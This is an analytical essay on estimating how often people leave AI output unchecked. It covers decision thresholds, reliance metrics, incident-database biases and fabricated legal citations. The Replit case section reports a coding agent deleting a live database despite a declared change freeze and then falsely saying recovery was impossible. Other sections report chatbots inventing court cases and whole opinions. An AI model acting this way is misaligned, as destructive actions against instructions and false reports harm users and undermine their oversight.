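# Measuring How Often People Over-Delegate to AI Systems

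## What counts as over-delegation and how its rate is defined

Over-delegation to an AI system means not checking its output or actions when a check would have been worthwhile. The output may be a legal brief, a block of code or a list of references. The actions may be commands that a software agent runs on somebody's computer, or the steering of a car that still needs a driver to watch the road. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were already writing about this habit in the 1990s, usually calling it *overreliance* or *complacency*.

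The best-known examples of over-delegation are the ones that went badly, such as court filings that cite nonexistent cases. They show that over-delegation happens, but not how often, because nobody records all the times someone skipped a check and nothing went wrong, or checked carefully and found nothing. An estimate of frequency needs a definition that covers those uneventful occasions too, and a denominator.

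### When a check is worth making

Whether a person should check depends on how reliable the AI is, how much is at stake and how much the check costs. Let *p* be the chance that the output contains an error, *k* the share of errors that a check would catch, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Leaving the output unchecked is over-delegation when

*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*

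The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Take an AI that errs 2% of the time (*p* = 0.02), a check that catches 80% of errors (*k* = 0.8) and a cost of $5 per check. If an error would cost $500, the check prevents $8 of losses on average, so skipping it leaves a person $3 worse off on average. If an error would cost $100, the check prevents only $1.60, so skipping it is reasonable and checking leaves the person $3.40 worse off. Checking and skipping break even when an error would cost $312.50. An *unchecked use*, one in which nobody examined the AI's work before it took effect, can therefore be either a mistake or a reasonable choice.

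The verdict can change while the person's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a newer model errs 1% of the time. The expected saving on the $500 task drops to $4, and somebody who was wrong to skip the check last year is right to skip it now. A reviewer who catches only 40% of the old model's errors arrives at the same $4. (That second result looks perverse, since it excuses bad checkers from checking. But a check that finds little really isn't worth much, and the remedy is a better check.)

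Checks also vary in thoroughness. Suppose a quick glance costs $1 and catches half the errors. With $200 at stake, the full check isn't worth making, because it costs $5 and prevents only $3.20 in expected losses. The glance is worth making because it prevents $2. Someone who does neither is over-delegating, even though they were right to skip the full check.

The cost of checking varies enormously between tasks. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI that claims a maze has a way out. If the AI draws the path, a person can trace it in moments. If it only answers "yes", the person has to solve the maze to check the answer. When verifying takes about as much effort as doing the task by hand, people will sometimes skip it, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. A fabricated citation sits near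 the cheap end, because a search will usually settle whether the case exists. (Whether a *real* case supports the sentence that cites it takes longer to establish.)

*L* has to include losses to other people, because a base rate that left them out would miss much of what makes over-delegation a problem. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's recommendation or put in the effort to solve the task alone. Even if she is more accurate than the AI, she may rationally accept its recommendation because the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort it would take. The paper classes this as overreliance that arises from incentives, not from a mistake in her reasoning. Suppose she works at a law firm, where she keeps the hour she saves but the client bears most of the loss from a bad filing. Skipping the check may pass the test if *L* includes only her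 own stake, but it probably fails if *L* includes the client's.

### Misuse, disuse and the standard of optimal monitoring

People can also delegate too little. In their 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two errors the names that human-factors researchers still use. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the real danger was. They added a third term, *abuse*,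 for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

Over-delegation corresponds to misuse, while disuse corresponds to checking work that wasn't worth checking or doing by hand what the AI would have done well enough. In a study that measures only over-delegation, an office where everybody checks everything would get a perfect score, even if each check cost $5 and saved $1.60.

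*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance", which assumes that the optimal level of monitoring is known. Moray and Inagaki, two human-factors researchers, had argued in 2000 that complacency can be shown only against a standard of optimal monitoring. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that calling an operator complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in a poorly designed system.

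That position rests on the fact that an operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once and has to glance at each in turn. Each instrument has a best frequency of looking, which depends on how the system is behaving. An operator who looks that often will still miss things that happen between glances, so a missed signal doesn't show that the operator looked too rarely. To show that, an investigator has to compare the actual frequency with the best one. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, adds that the best frequency is very difficult to define rigorously for people who supervise automation. It also distinguishes looking from noticing, since an operator may look at the right moment and still fail to recognise what is on the display.

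Working through the inequality in dollars gives the same result. Suppose the AI in the example produces 1,000 outputs, each with $100 at stake, and nobody checks them. About 20 will contain an error. Checking every output would have stopped 16 of those errors and saved $1,600, but it would have cost $5,000. Skipping the checks was therefore not over-delegation, even though each of the 16 errors will look like negligence to whoever investigates it afterwards.

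At least one attempt to build the missing standard led to a different conclusion about existing data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the optimal sampling behaviour for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated, and assigns a penalty to each departure from it. Applied to earlier experimental results, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient as the session went on, which does not fit the conclusion that they had grown complacent. The optimal strategy in that model was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, whereas in the inequality above, a lower *p* always weakens the case for a check. Two reasonable-looking standards can thus disagree about the same operator,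 so researchers who report a rate of over-delegation should state which standard they used.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Monitoring the automation therefore takes time from other tasks, and *c* should include that time.

### How studies of AI advice grade reliance

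Most research on AI advice judges people's reliance by outcome, without setting a standard for when reliance is appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives a broader definition that includes handing a decision to an AI "when it is inappropriate to do so", but doesn't specify what makes it inappropriate. Incident classification can also depend on outcomes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to label incident reports as overreliance or not, and one criterion is that users failed to question outputs that "turned out to be wrong". Under that criterion, failing to check an output never counts as overreliance if the output happened to be right, however reckless it was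 not to check.

Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and think it is the wrong thing to measure. If a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should take the AI's answer when unsure, but outcome grading counts that choice as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Similarly, suppose the AI makes the same recommendation for two loan applications with identical features, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Following the AI was then "appropriate" once and "inappropriate" once, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the human or the AI is *expected* to do better. The inequality is a strategy-graded measure that also accounts for the effort of checking.

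*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) shows how a person can score above zero for overreliance while making the best choice available. Its simulated people choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or spend effort verifying it. The outcome-based score for overreliance counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as ½. Suppose the AI is correct 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting unchecked is the best choice. A person who does so every time scores 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 for overreliance, even though her *regret*, the value she lost compared with the best choice, is zero.

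Overreliance and regret can rank situations in opposite orders. In Biswas's simulations, a poor AI on hard tasks produced an overreliance score of 0.280 and a regret of 0.167. A good AI on hard tasks produced less overreliance (0.119) but much more regret (0.441). The poor AI's users accepted a lot of bad answers, but they lost less by it because they would have done badly alone as well. The agents were simulated, so the figures are no guide to real offices, but they show that a count of bad answers accepted can be higher where the loss is smaller.

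The same problem occurs in real experiments. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes human-AI teams that do better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone. That pattern suggests that the human relied on the AI too little. But when the same decisions are graded by outcome, most of the loss comes from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which counts as relying on it too much.

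They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own. She over-relies if her level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. Let R be the rational decision-maker's expected payoff, B the person's expected payoff, and Rᵐ the best payoff anyone could get at the person's reliance level. Let Δ be the difference between R and the payoff of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The *reliance loss*, (R − Rᵐ)/Δ, is what she loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, (Rᵐ − B)/Δ, is what she loses by following it on the wrong occasions.

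Discrimination loss has an exact analogue in checking. Suppose the AI in the first example produces 100 outputs, 20 with $500 at stake and 80 with $100. The right policy is to check only the 20 with $500 at stake. Someone who checks 20 outputs at random will check about four of those and miss about 16. They leave the correct share of outputs unchecked, 80%, but over-delegate on about 16% of all outputs.

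Guo and colleagues' measure is hard to use outside the laboratory because it requires the person's own answer from before they saw the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a brief usually has no such answer. Even with one, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the two answers agree. An outsider can at best observe whether anyone reviewed the AI's output, and often cannot observe that either.

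### From behaviour to known cases

Often the only thing on record is a list of failures. The chain that connects such a list to people's behaviour has five links:

recorded cases = *N* × *a* × *u* × *e* × *d*

*N* is the number of items of some kind, such as filings or papers. The share that people produced with AI is *a*, the share of those that nobody checked is *u*, and the share of unchecked items that contain a consequential error is *e*. The *detection share*, *d*, is the fraction of those errors that somebody notices and records in a public list or ruling.

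Suppose 100,000 documents produce 50 recorded cases, and 20% of the documents involved AI. At least two quite different worlds fit.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unchecked | 2,000 (*u* = 0.1) | 10,000 (*u* = 0.5) |
| Unchecked, with a consequential error | 200 (*e* = 0.1) | 500 (*e* = 0.05) |
| Recorded cases | 50 (*d* = 0.25) | 50 (*d* = 0.1) |

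People skip the check one time in ten in World A and one time in two in World B, but the list of 50 is the same in both. The list determines only the product *u* × *e* × *d*, which is 50/20,000, or 0.0025. The share of AI-assisted documents that went unchecked could therefore be anywhere from 0.25%, if every unchecked document had an error and every error reached the list, to nearly 100%. Narrowing the range takes separate evidence on *e* and *d*. Trends are also ambiguous, since a list that doubles in a year might mean that people became careless, that twice as many of them used AI, or that more people went looking for errors.

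The chain also leaves out errors that get past people who do check. Suppose 10% of the 18,000 checked documents in World A also had a consequential error, and checks caught 80% of those errors. Then 360 errors would survive, and at the same detection share 90 of them would reach the list, compared with 50 from unchecked documents. In World B, the same calculation adds only 10. Unless the entries on a list show whether anyone checked the document, a reader cannot tell which ones are evidence of missing checks.

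The *base rate* of over-delegation is the share of all relevant uses in which it occurs. It equals *u* multiplied by the share of unchecked uses that deserved a check. Suppose every unchecked document in World A deserved a check, but only one in ten did in World B. Over-delegation then occurs in 10% of AI-assisted documents in World A and 5% in World B, even though World B has five times as many unchecked documents.

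### Rates per action, session, user and document

The rate of over-delegation depends on the unit used to count it, even with a perfect record of who checked what. Suppose a user has 20 sessions a month with a coding agent that runs 50 commands per session, and each command independently has a 1% chance of going unchecked when it deserved a check. The rate per command is 1%. The rate per session, meaning the chance that a session contains at least one such command, is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The rate per user over the month is practically 100%.

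The per-session and per-user rates depend heavily on whether lapses are independent, and real lapses probably cluster. If the same 1% of commands all come from one user in a hundred who never checks anything, the rate is 1% whether it is measured per command, per session or per user.

Heavy users can also make the share of documents that go unchecked differ from the share of people who don't check. If nine lawyers each draft 10 documents with AI and check every one, and a tenth drafts 910 and checks none, then 91% of the documents go unchecked, but only 10% of the lawyers fail to check. Both figures are correct. The first bears on how much unchecked work reaches the courts, and the second on how common the habit is among lawyers.

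The most useful unit to count is generally each decision about whether to check the AI's work, but this unit is sometimes unclear. When a user turns on auto-approve, which lets a coding agent act without asking about each action, hundreds of unexamined actions may follow from that one decision. This could be counted as one delegation or as hundreds. A long document raises a similar problem. If a writer checks 29 of 30 references, the rate of unchecked references is about 3%, but the rate of documents with an unchecked reference is 100%. The loss may fall on the whole document if one bad reference is enough to discredit it.

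### "Ever", "usually" and "this time"

In surveys, the wording of a question about people's habits also determines what it measures. "Have you ever used AI output without checking it?" gives the share of people who have done so at least once. The "no" answers to "Do you usually check?" give the share who skip the check more often than not. "Did you check this time?" gives the share of *uses* that went unchecked. The table shows how people would answer honestly in three populations whose members each use AI 20 times.

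| How people behave | Ever skipped a check | Usually skip | Skipped this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone skips 1 check in 20 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| One person in ten never checks, the rest always do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone skips 12 checks in 20 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

"Ever" gives the same figure for the first and third populations, though people in the third skip twelve times as many checks. That figure also only goes up. Someone who skipped a check once in 2023 will always truthfully answer "yes", and the more people use AI, the more of them will have skipped at least one, even if they become more careful per use. The figure for "usually" moves in jumps. It would fall from 100% to zero if everyone in the third population began to check 11 times in 20 instead of 8. Only "this time", asked about a random sample of uses, estimates *u*. Asked about a random sample of *people*, it weights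 the occasional user and the tenth lawyer equally, and would put the unchecked share in that example at 10% instead of 91%.

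## Case reports and incident lists

A case of over-delegation becomes famous only if somebody notices it, traces it to an AI system and makes it public. Comparable cases are lost at each step, so the famous ones are not a random sample of uses. How well they represent the rest depends on who was looking and what they thought worth reporting.

### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was making for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. The agent wrote the code and also had direct access to the database, which held 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-capitals warnings, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. He had also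 wrongly assumed that the app's test version had its own database. After the deletion the agent wrongly told him that recovery was impossible, but he restored the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reported.

The public heard about the deletion because Lemkin had been posting about the experiment on X since 13 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit's chief executive replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and that test and live databases would be separate from then on.

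Lemkin may have over-delegated when he gave the agent its access, but this is less clear than the headlines suggested. Reviewing every command was probably worth his time because live data was exposed, but it probably would not have been if, as he believed, a mistake could only damage a test copy. His clearer mistake was relying afterwards on the agent's claim about recovery. Trying to restore the data was an easy way to check that claim, and a whole database was at stake. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

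In the other case, Deloitte Australia was paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to write a 237-page report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department put it on its website in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, found more than a dozen fabricated items that the report attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times, and he alerted the media. In October the department published a revised version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI system, as Fortune (2025) reported. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee, according to Newsday (2025).

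Press coverage left open which passages the model had drafted and who, if anyone, had looked over the references before delivery. If nobody had, this was almost certainly over-delegation, because a search for a cited paper takes minutes. If somebody had looked and missed the errors, it was a failed check, which calls for a different remedy. (Weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported a similar case involving a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. One scandal may well prompt people to look for the next, in which case two stories in two months are weak evidence of a trend.)

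### What a case has to get through

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the route into a public database as a funnel and argue that the biases along it multiply. Nearly every stage leaves out cases, so the known number is too low. Some stages also distort the picture given by the cases that remain.

Unchecked use of an AI system can appear in a case report or incident list only if the AI made an error. Because these sources leave out the times the AI made no error, unchecked use looks both rarer and more dangerous than it is.

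The error must then cause harm or come close to it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to leave out hallucinations that stay in private drafts and have no consequential use. That rule excludes lucky escapes, but it also excludes errors that users catch by checking, such as an invented case that a lawyer deletes before filing. Careful users therefore look rarer than they are. Incident lists also tend to miss slow damage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident reports favour acute, legally visible and alarming events over harm that accumulates. An office that accepts slightly wrong forecasts every month is unlikely to appear on any list, however much money it loses.

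Somebody also has to notice an error before it can be reported. An empty database is hard to miss, but exposing a fabricated reference takes a search, and spotting a plausible but wrong summary may take an expert. Known cases therefore undercount the errors and over-represent those that are easy to prove.

Attributing errors to AI can bias the count in either direction. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people may conceal unsanctioned use at work or in universities, so such use could be common but rarely reported. People also sometimes blame AI for human mistakes. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to confirm that a source establishes AI involvement, rather than rely on suspicion or an unreliable detector.

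Someone then has to report the error, and the person best placed to do so is often the one it would embarrass. This lowers the count, probably by a lot. Lemkin was unusual because he was already describing his project publicly as he worked on it.

Finally, journalists and database editors have to find the case interesting. Their choices leave out some cases, but they are also the most likely reason for people to overestimate how common failures are, since many outlets repeat the same vivid story and can make a few cases seem like many. Famous names also attract coverage, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects under-reporting to grow as AI becomes routine and individual incidents attract less coverage. A fall in the number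 of stories could therefore mean that people have become more careful or only that editors have lost interest.

### Why courts produce more known cases than offices

Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit benefit from finding errors in a filing and are trained to find them. Filings are usually public, and a judge may explain in a written ruling what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, the invented precedents came to light after opposing lawyers could not find them.

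The reader of an office memo is usually a colleague with no reason to look for mistakes. If she finds one, she will probably just fix it, and neither the author nor the employer gains much from publicizing it. The table uses invented figures to follow 1,000 consequential errors in each setting.

| Errors remaining after each stage | Court filings | Office memos |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
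| Somebody notices | 500 | 200 |
| Somebody traces the error to AI | 400 | 100 |
| Somebody reports it outside the organisation | 200 | 5 |
| A journalist or database editor takes it up | 100 | 1 |

The two groups made the same number of errors, but anyone who counted only the known cases would conclude that lawyers are a hundred times worse than office workers. Deloitte's report fell between the two settings. It was private consultancy work, but the department published it, and one reader, Rudge, happened to know the scholars whose work it misrepresented. If the department had kept the report internal, Rudge would probably never have seen it.

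### Outcome bias

Even an accurate case report can lead readers to judge the person in it unfairly, because they know how the case turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the decision-maker could have known. In one of their scenarios, a doctor performs a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, though the doctor had the same information in both cases.

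Atherton and McGregor warn their editors about a related error, hindsight bias, which means treating a risk as though it had been obvious at the time because a later recall or verdict exposed it. Outcome bias can persist even when everyone agrees on what the risk was, as in the doctor's case, where both versions state the 8% risk.

Suppose 1,000 people each leave the same kind of output unchecked, and 1% of the outputs contain a harmful error. The ten people with those outputs look reckless, and the other 990, who finish work early, look efficient. But they all made the same decision with the same information, so either all of them over-delegated or none of them did. If the check was worth making, a list of the ten misses 99% of the over-delegation, and if it wasn't, all ten entries are false alarms. Readers can't tell which is true from a list of bad outcomes.

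### How incident databases choose their entries

Volunteers and editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive. Its purpose is to make similar incidents less likely to recur, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and a collection can serve that purpose without being representative. For some of the early entries, researchers ran Google searches and read promising links in the first three pages of results, according to the database's own history. They left out results that were hypothetical or involved no real harm.

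Entries now start as submissions. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submitted articles they happened to read rather than searching systematically. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) estimates that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, nearly all through English-language reports. One prolific submitter described searching for more reports on an incident until the articles added nothing new or time ran out.

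An editor then asks whether the source describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The editor does not ask whether anyone checked the AI's work, so an entry can involve a careful user, a careless one or no user at all. A researcher who wants cases of over-delegation therefore has to read the underlying reports.

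The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated list, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents there and 5,312 *hazards* (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event and language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news for months can become several entries. The automated summaries can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

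Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases in which chatbots had encouraged US users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. From usage figures, they estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought help with these problems had roughly tripled, so the rate of bad responses had fallen by almost half while matching entries rose nearly tenfold. The estimates are rough, since they extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and they concern a different harm from over-delegation. But they show how much a news-based list can differ from the rate in both level and trend.

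The people who run these lists mostly agree that the lists cannot be used to calculate rates. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure (how much people used the systems). The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably captures only a subset of incidents, and its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses shares of media coverage.

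Ratios within a list can also be misleading. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company Anaconda, collected 487 public records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that needed a person's approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. This difference mostly reflects how the records reached the catalogue, and Kumar and colleagues decline to attribute it to autonomy. The group with approval contained only one attack observed in the wild and one failure without an attacker, while the autonomous group contained 33 records of these two kinds. Nearly all the other records in the catalogue are vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated or disclosed before anyone came to harm.

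The catalogue also has 36 records in which a person acted on an AI's output, the category closest to a lawyer filing an unchecked brief. Real harm occurred in 31 of them, or 86%. That share greatly overstates how often acting on AI output ends in harm, because such uses rarely become public unless they go wrong.

### Estimating the cases that no list contains

Disease registries also miss patients, and epidemiologists can estimate how many with *capture-recapture*, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate the number of cases on none of them. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts it to registries with error-prone diagnostic signals. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) likewise uses several reporting systems to estimate how many fatal incidents none of them recorded.

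Take two invented lists of AI failures. List A has 400 cases, list B has 300, and 120 cases are on both, so the lists contain 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different cases. List B can serve as a test of list A. The editors of A found 120 of B's 300 cases, or 40%. If B's cases are typical, they also found about 40% of *all* cases, which makes the total

400 / 0.4 = 400 × 300 / 120 = 1,000

About 420 cases are then on neither list.

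The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news reports violate that assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and list A has 400 of them. The editors of list B find 200 independently, 80 of which are also on A, and then copy another 100 from A. List B now has 300 cases and the overlap is 180, so the formula gives 400 × 300 / 180, or about 667. The estimate is a third too low because the copying made A look more complete than it was.

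The estimate can be even worse without any copying, if both sets of editors like the same kind of story. Say that 200 of the 1,000 cases are spectacular and each list has a 90% chance of including each one, while the other 800 are dull and each list has a 5% chance of including each one. Each list will have about 220 cases, with about 164 in common. The formula gives a total of 295. The two lists together contain 276 different cases, so they look almost complete, although they miss 724.

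Both problems probably affect the real databases. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources, and journalists' preference for dramatic stories influences which incidents both include. Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If someone comparing the two original lists misses 20 of the 120 shared cases because their titles differ, the estimated total rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

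Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. They warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample.

Independent lists would fix the copying but would still leave out errors that nobody could have noticed, so their overlap can't be used to estimate how many such errors exist. If there were another 5,000 errors in memos that nobody reread, the lists would still have 400 and 300 cases with 120 in common, and the estimate would still be 1,000.

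## Court filings with fabricated citations

Court filings are the best place to attempt a base rate, because some data exist for both the numerator and the denominator. Judges write rulings about the fabricated citations they come across, which provide a numerator. Researchers have run AI detectors over archives of filings, which provides a partial denominator. Combining the two takes some work because they cover different documents and different people.

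*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, set the pattern for later cases. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing, with quotations, at least six decisions that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, records their explanation that their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, 2023).

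Asking ChatGPT for the full opinions was a check with a *k* close to zero, because a tool that can invent a case can also invent its text.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the AI use more than in passing. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. He generally leaves out cases in which AI use was only alleged, but includes some, which he calls a judgment call.

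The total has grown quickly. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain*, a paper from October 2026 on AI models that check legal authority, gives it as 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026 alone. In 933 matters a party cited a *real* authority for something it doesn't support. (A matter can contain both this error and an invented case.)

About two thirds of the entries are American. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries out of 2,184. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves (pro se litigants) and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 US entries of all kinds for 2023 and 37 for 2024, and broke down the later years as follows.

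| US entries | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Pro se litigants | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

Not every entry in Charlotin's database led to a sanction, although people sometimes quote the total as a number of sanctions. Judges imposed a monetary sanction in 19% of the 2025 entries and 9% of the 2026 ones. The 2026 share may rise, because judges often order the lawyer to explain first and decide on a penalty later. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy of the database from late January 2026, 20 record only a warning and 9 record no outcome.

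Entries also don't correspond one-to-one with filings. Some lawsuits have two entries, and one decision can cover several documents, as the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) did with multiple briefs by the same lawyers. The number of entries therefore only roughly indicates how many documents contained fabrications, even among those that came to a judge's attention.

The evidence that AI was responsible is often indirect. Vaquill found that the database entries named a tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer cases. Most of the others list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Humans can invent citations too. In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point to one in a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. They describe such fabrications as rare before language models, so I expect few invented cases to be wrongly blamed on AI. This error could be more common with misdescribed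 cases, because lawyers have always misdescribed cases without AI.

A few entries are doubtful examples of over-delegation. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a nonexistent case that came from Bloomberg Law, an established research service. The judge attributed the error to reliance on that service and refused to impose sanctions. If a source is usually right, *p* is small, and not checking it again may be reasonable.

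Liu and colleagues merged their own research with Charlotin's data to build a collection of more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, so the collection cannot serve as the independent second list that capture-recapture requires.

### How many filings involve AI

The denominator, the number of filings written with AI, is harder to measure because few people disclose that a chatbot wrote theirs. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) estimated it by running 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 drawn at random from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and pro se litigants. It leans towards lawyers because the complaints come from RECAP, an archive to which users of a browser extension upload the documents they download, and those users are disproportionately attorneys,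 journalists and legal researchers.

Pangram flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The last two figures are based on only 21 and 36 flagged complaints, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 16% for 2025 and 13% to 24% for 2026.

False alarms have little effect on the estimate. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. At that rate, 200 complaints would produce a false alarm about one time in four, compared with 21 flags in 2025. Misses are a bigger concern. Shah and Levy cite an evaluation in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text, and correcting for that would raise the estimate only from 10.5% to about 11%. But Pangram detects AI-written text, whereas the risk comes from using AI for research. A lawyer who asks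 a chatbot for supporting cases and then writes the argument herself may leave nothing to detect, although her citations are the ones that need checking. Pangram can also flag a complaint whose author found the citations himself and used AI only to tidy the prose.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined 12,842 civil rights and "other statutory" complaints, all filed by people without lawyers. He scored each on three features that tend to distinguish AI prose: even sentence lengths, a high density of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints whose average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile. Many people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of earlier complaints that met the same threshold. This left 13.9% of free-form complaints, 4.3% of those on standard court forms, and 9.8% overall.

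Because of the subtraction, 13.9% is a poor estimate of how many people used AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score flags 60% of AI-drafted complaints and 5% of the rest. Each complaint that switches from human to AI drafting then adds only 0.55 to the expected number of flags, so a net rise of 13.9% would mean that AI drafted about 25% of complaints. The estimate also depends on the threshold, ranging from 15.4% with a looser one to 10.3% with a stricter one. Finally, it is an average over nearly three years from the end of November 2022. AI use was rising during that time, so the share at the end was presumably higher.

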